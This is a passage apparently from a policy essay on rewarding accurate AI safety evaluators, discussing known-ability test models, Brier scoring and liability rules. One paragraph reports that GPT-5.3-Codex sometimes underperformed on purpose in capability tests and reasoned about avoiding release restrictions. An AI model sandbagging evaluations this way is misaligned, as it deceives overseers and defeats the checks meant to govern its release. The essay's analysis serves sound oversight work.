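AI evaluators can also repeat their tests on the same model, whereas a rater can observe a company's performance in a given year only once. Irregular reran its tests on two older OpenAI models to compare them with GPT-5.3-Codex. Other testers can also try better tools or instructions. An evaluator might then discover within weeks that it was too lenient, or gather enough evidence to drop a precautionary flag.

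This advantage is smaller for some dangers than others. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's public evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 and found that the verdict depended mostly on sessions in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. Such sessions are expensive to repeat, and other experts might judge the same answers differently.

A model may also perform badly on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose when tested on its abilities, and sometimes reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its release. If a model hides an ability in the same way each time, repeating the test will only make the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer.

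The developers' record does not show that they over-flag. They flagged models near a threshold when the evidence was uncertain, and the one flag that later tests clearly settled was correct. The argument that evaluators will over-flag applies better to a government institute or a donor-funded non-profit, which loses little when a release is late, than to an auditor that needs the developer to hire it again.

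### Testing evaluators on models whose abilities are known

To reward evaluators for telling dangerous models from safe ones, a regulator has to count needless flags against them without waiting for a disaster. It could test them on models whose abilities it already knew, asking which were dangerous. Developers could supply these models by training copies of one model with and without a particular skill, such as breaking into a certain kind of network. If half the models had the skill, an evaluator that flagged all of them would be wrong half the time.

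Even a small test of this kind would expose very poor evaluators. An evaluator guessing at random would judge at least 15 out of 20 models correctly only about 2% of the time. A much larger test, with about 200 models per evaluator, would be needed to distinguish reliably between one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time.

The test may also measure the wrong skill. An evaluator that can judge a familiar model may struggle with a new one with abilities nobody has thought to test. It may also recognise that it is being tested and take more care than usual. For biological dangers, the regulator would first have to find out what each model could do. The trial by Hong and colleagues left that uncertain after eight weeks of work by 153 people.

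Another option is to have evaluators predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. Parry and colleagues did this with the laboratory trial, although their aim was to learn about biological risk. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave a median forecast of 16% success with AI help. The median virologist predicted 40%, which was further from the true figure of 5.2%. Only 17 virologists took part, so the gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that experts in a danger are good at estimating it.

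### Stated probabilities and the Brier score

An evaluator could also state the probability of a danger instead of deciding whether to flag it. A regulator could then grade these probabilities with the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) uses this score to compare AI models with human forecasters.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true risk is q and the evaluator reports p, its average score will be

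q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second part, q(1 − q), is the same whatever the evaluator reports. The first part is zero only when p equals q, so the evaluator does best by reporting its actual estimate of the risk.

| Reported risk, when the true risk is 5% | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 |
| 5% | 0.0475 |
| 10% | 0.0500 |
| 50% | 0.2500 |

An evaluator that habitually reports 50% to protect itself will score about five times as badly as an honest one. Stating probabilities would also let the evaluator report a 5% risk and leave lawmakers to decide whether that is enough to require safeguards.

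The score is much worse at detecting complacency. In the table, an evaluator that always reports no risk does only 0.0025 worse on average than one that reports the true 5%. Distinguishing that difference clearly from chance would take about 300 independent cases, or 60 years at five models a year. There is a 36% chance that the event never happens in the first 20 models, in which case the complacent evaluator will have the better score.

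Evaluators could build a record faster by forecasting events that are more common and easier to check than disasters. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI could have stated the probability that further tests would show Astra to be Critical, and anyone could have scored that forecast in September. The phrase "cannot rule out" is too vague to score, since it is compatible with a probability of 5% or 90%.

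Someone impartial would have to settle such questions. A developer that both made the forecast and ran the later tests could influence its own score. An evaluator may also affect the result, because a high forecast can lead the developer to restrict access to the model, so fewer outsiders can test it. The evaluator will still exaggerate the risk if it cares more about being sued for a missed danger than about its score.

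### Penalties for both kinds of error

Penalising AI evaluators for false alarms as well as missed dangers would in principle remove the bias towards caution, as it would for credit raters. But a regulator can rarely prove that an AI evaluator's alarm was false, so the penalty for false alarms would seldom apply.

Takáts's proposal for bank reports avoids this difficulty because banks would pay a fee for every report, justified or not. An AI regulator could similarly require any evaluator that raises a precautionary flag to pay for further tests and publish a firmer verdict within, say, 60 days. Evaluators would then have less reason to write "cannot rule out" instead of investigating. The tests would also help to show which flags should stay.

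Such a rule would also deter some justified flags, which could be disastrous if the danger were great enough. It would be particularly unsuitable for auditors hired by developers, who already risk losing a client whenever they raise an alarm. It makes more sense for evaluators with no commercial reason to avoid flagging problems. Even then, a small non-profit might stay silent because it could not afford the extra tests, unless the developer or the government had to share the cost.

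### Liability for poor procedure

A regulator could instead punish careless testing but not honest mistakes, as Section 933 partly does for raters and California's new rules do for AI auditors. An evaluator that had full access to a model, used good methods and disclosed the gaps in its evidence would not be liable if it overstated or understated the risk. It could then report a 5% risk as 5% without being penalised if the event later happened.

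However, procedural rules can quickly go out of date. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test could no longer measure the full extent of its abilities. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, and built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. A legal standard that named the old test would have protected an evaluator who kept using it after it had stopped being informative.

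A broader duty to use the best available methods would last longer, but courts would have to decide what those methods were. In biology, tests on written questions suggested far greater danger than the laboratory trial did, yet the trial took eight weeks and still left a wide range of possible effects. If the law required such a trial for every model, a developer might replace the model with a stronger one before the results arrived.

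An evaluator that wants to look careful may also keep choosing "cannot rule out", because a court is unlikely to call that verdict reckless. The rules could discourage this by requiring the evaluator to state, before testing begins, which results would clear the model.
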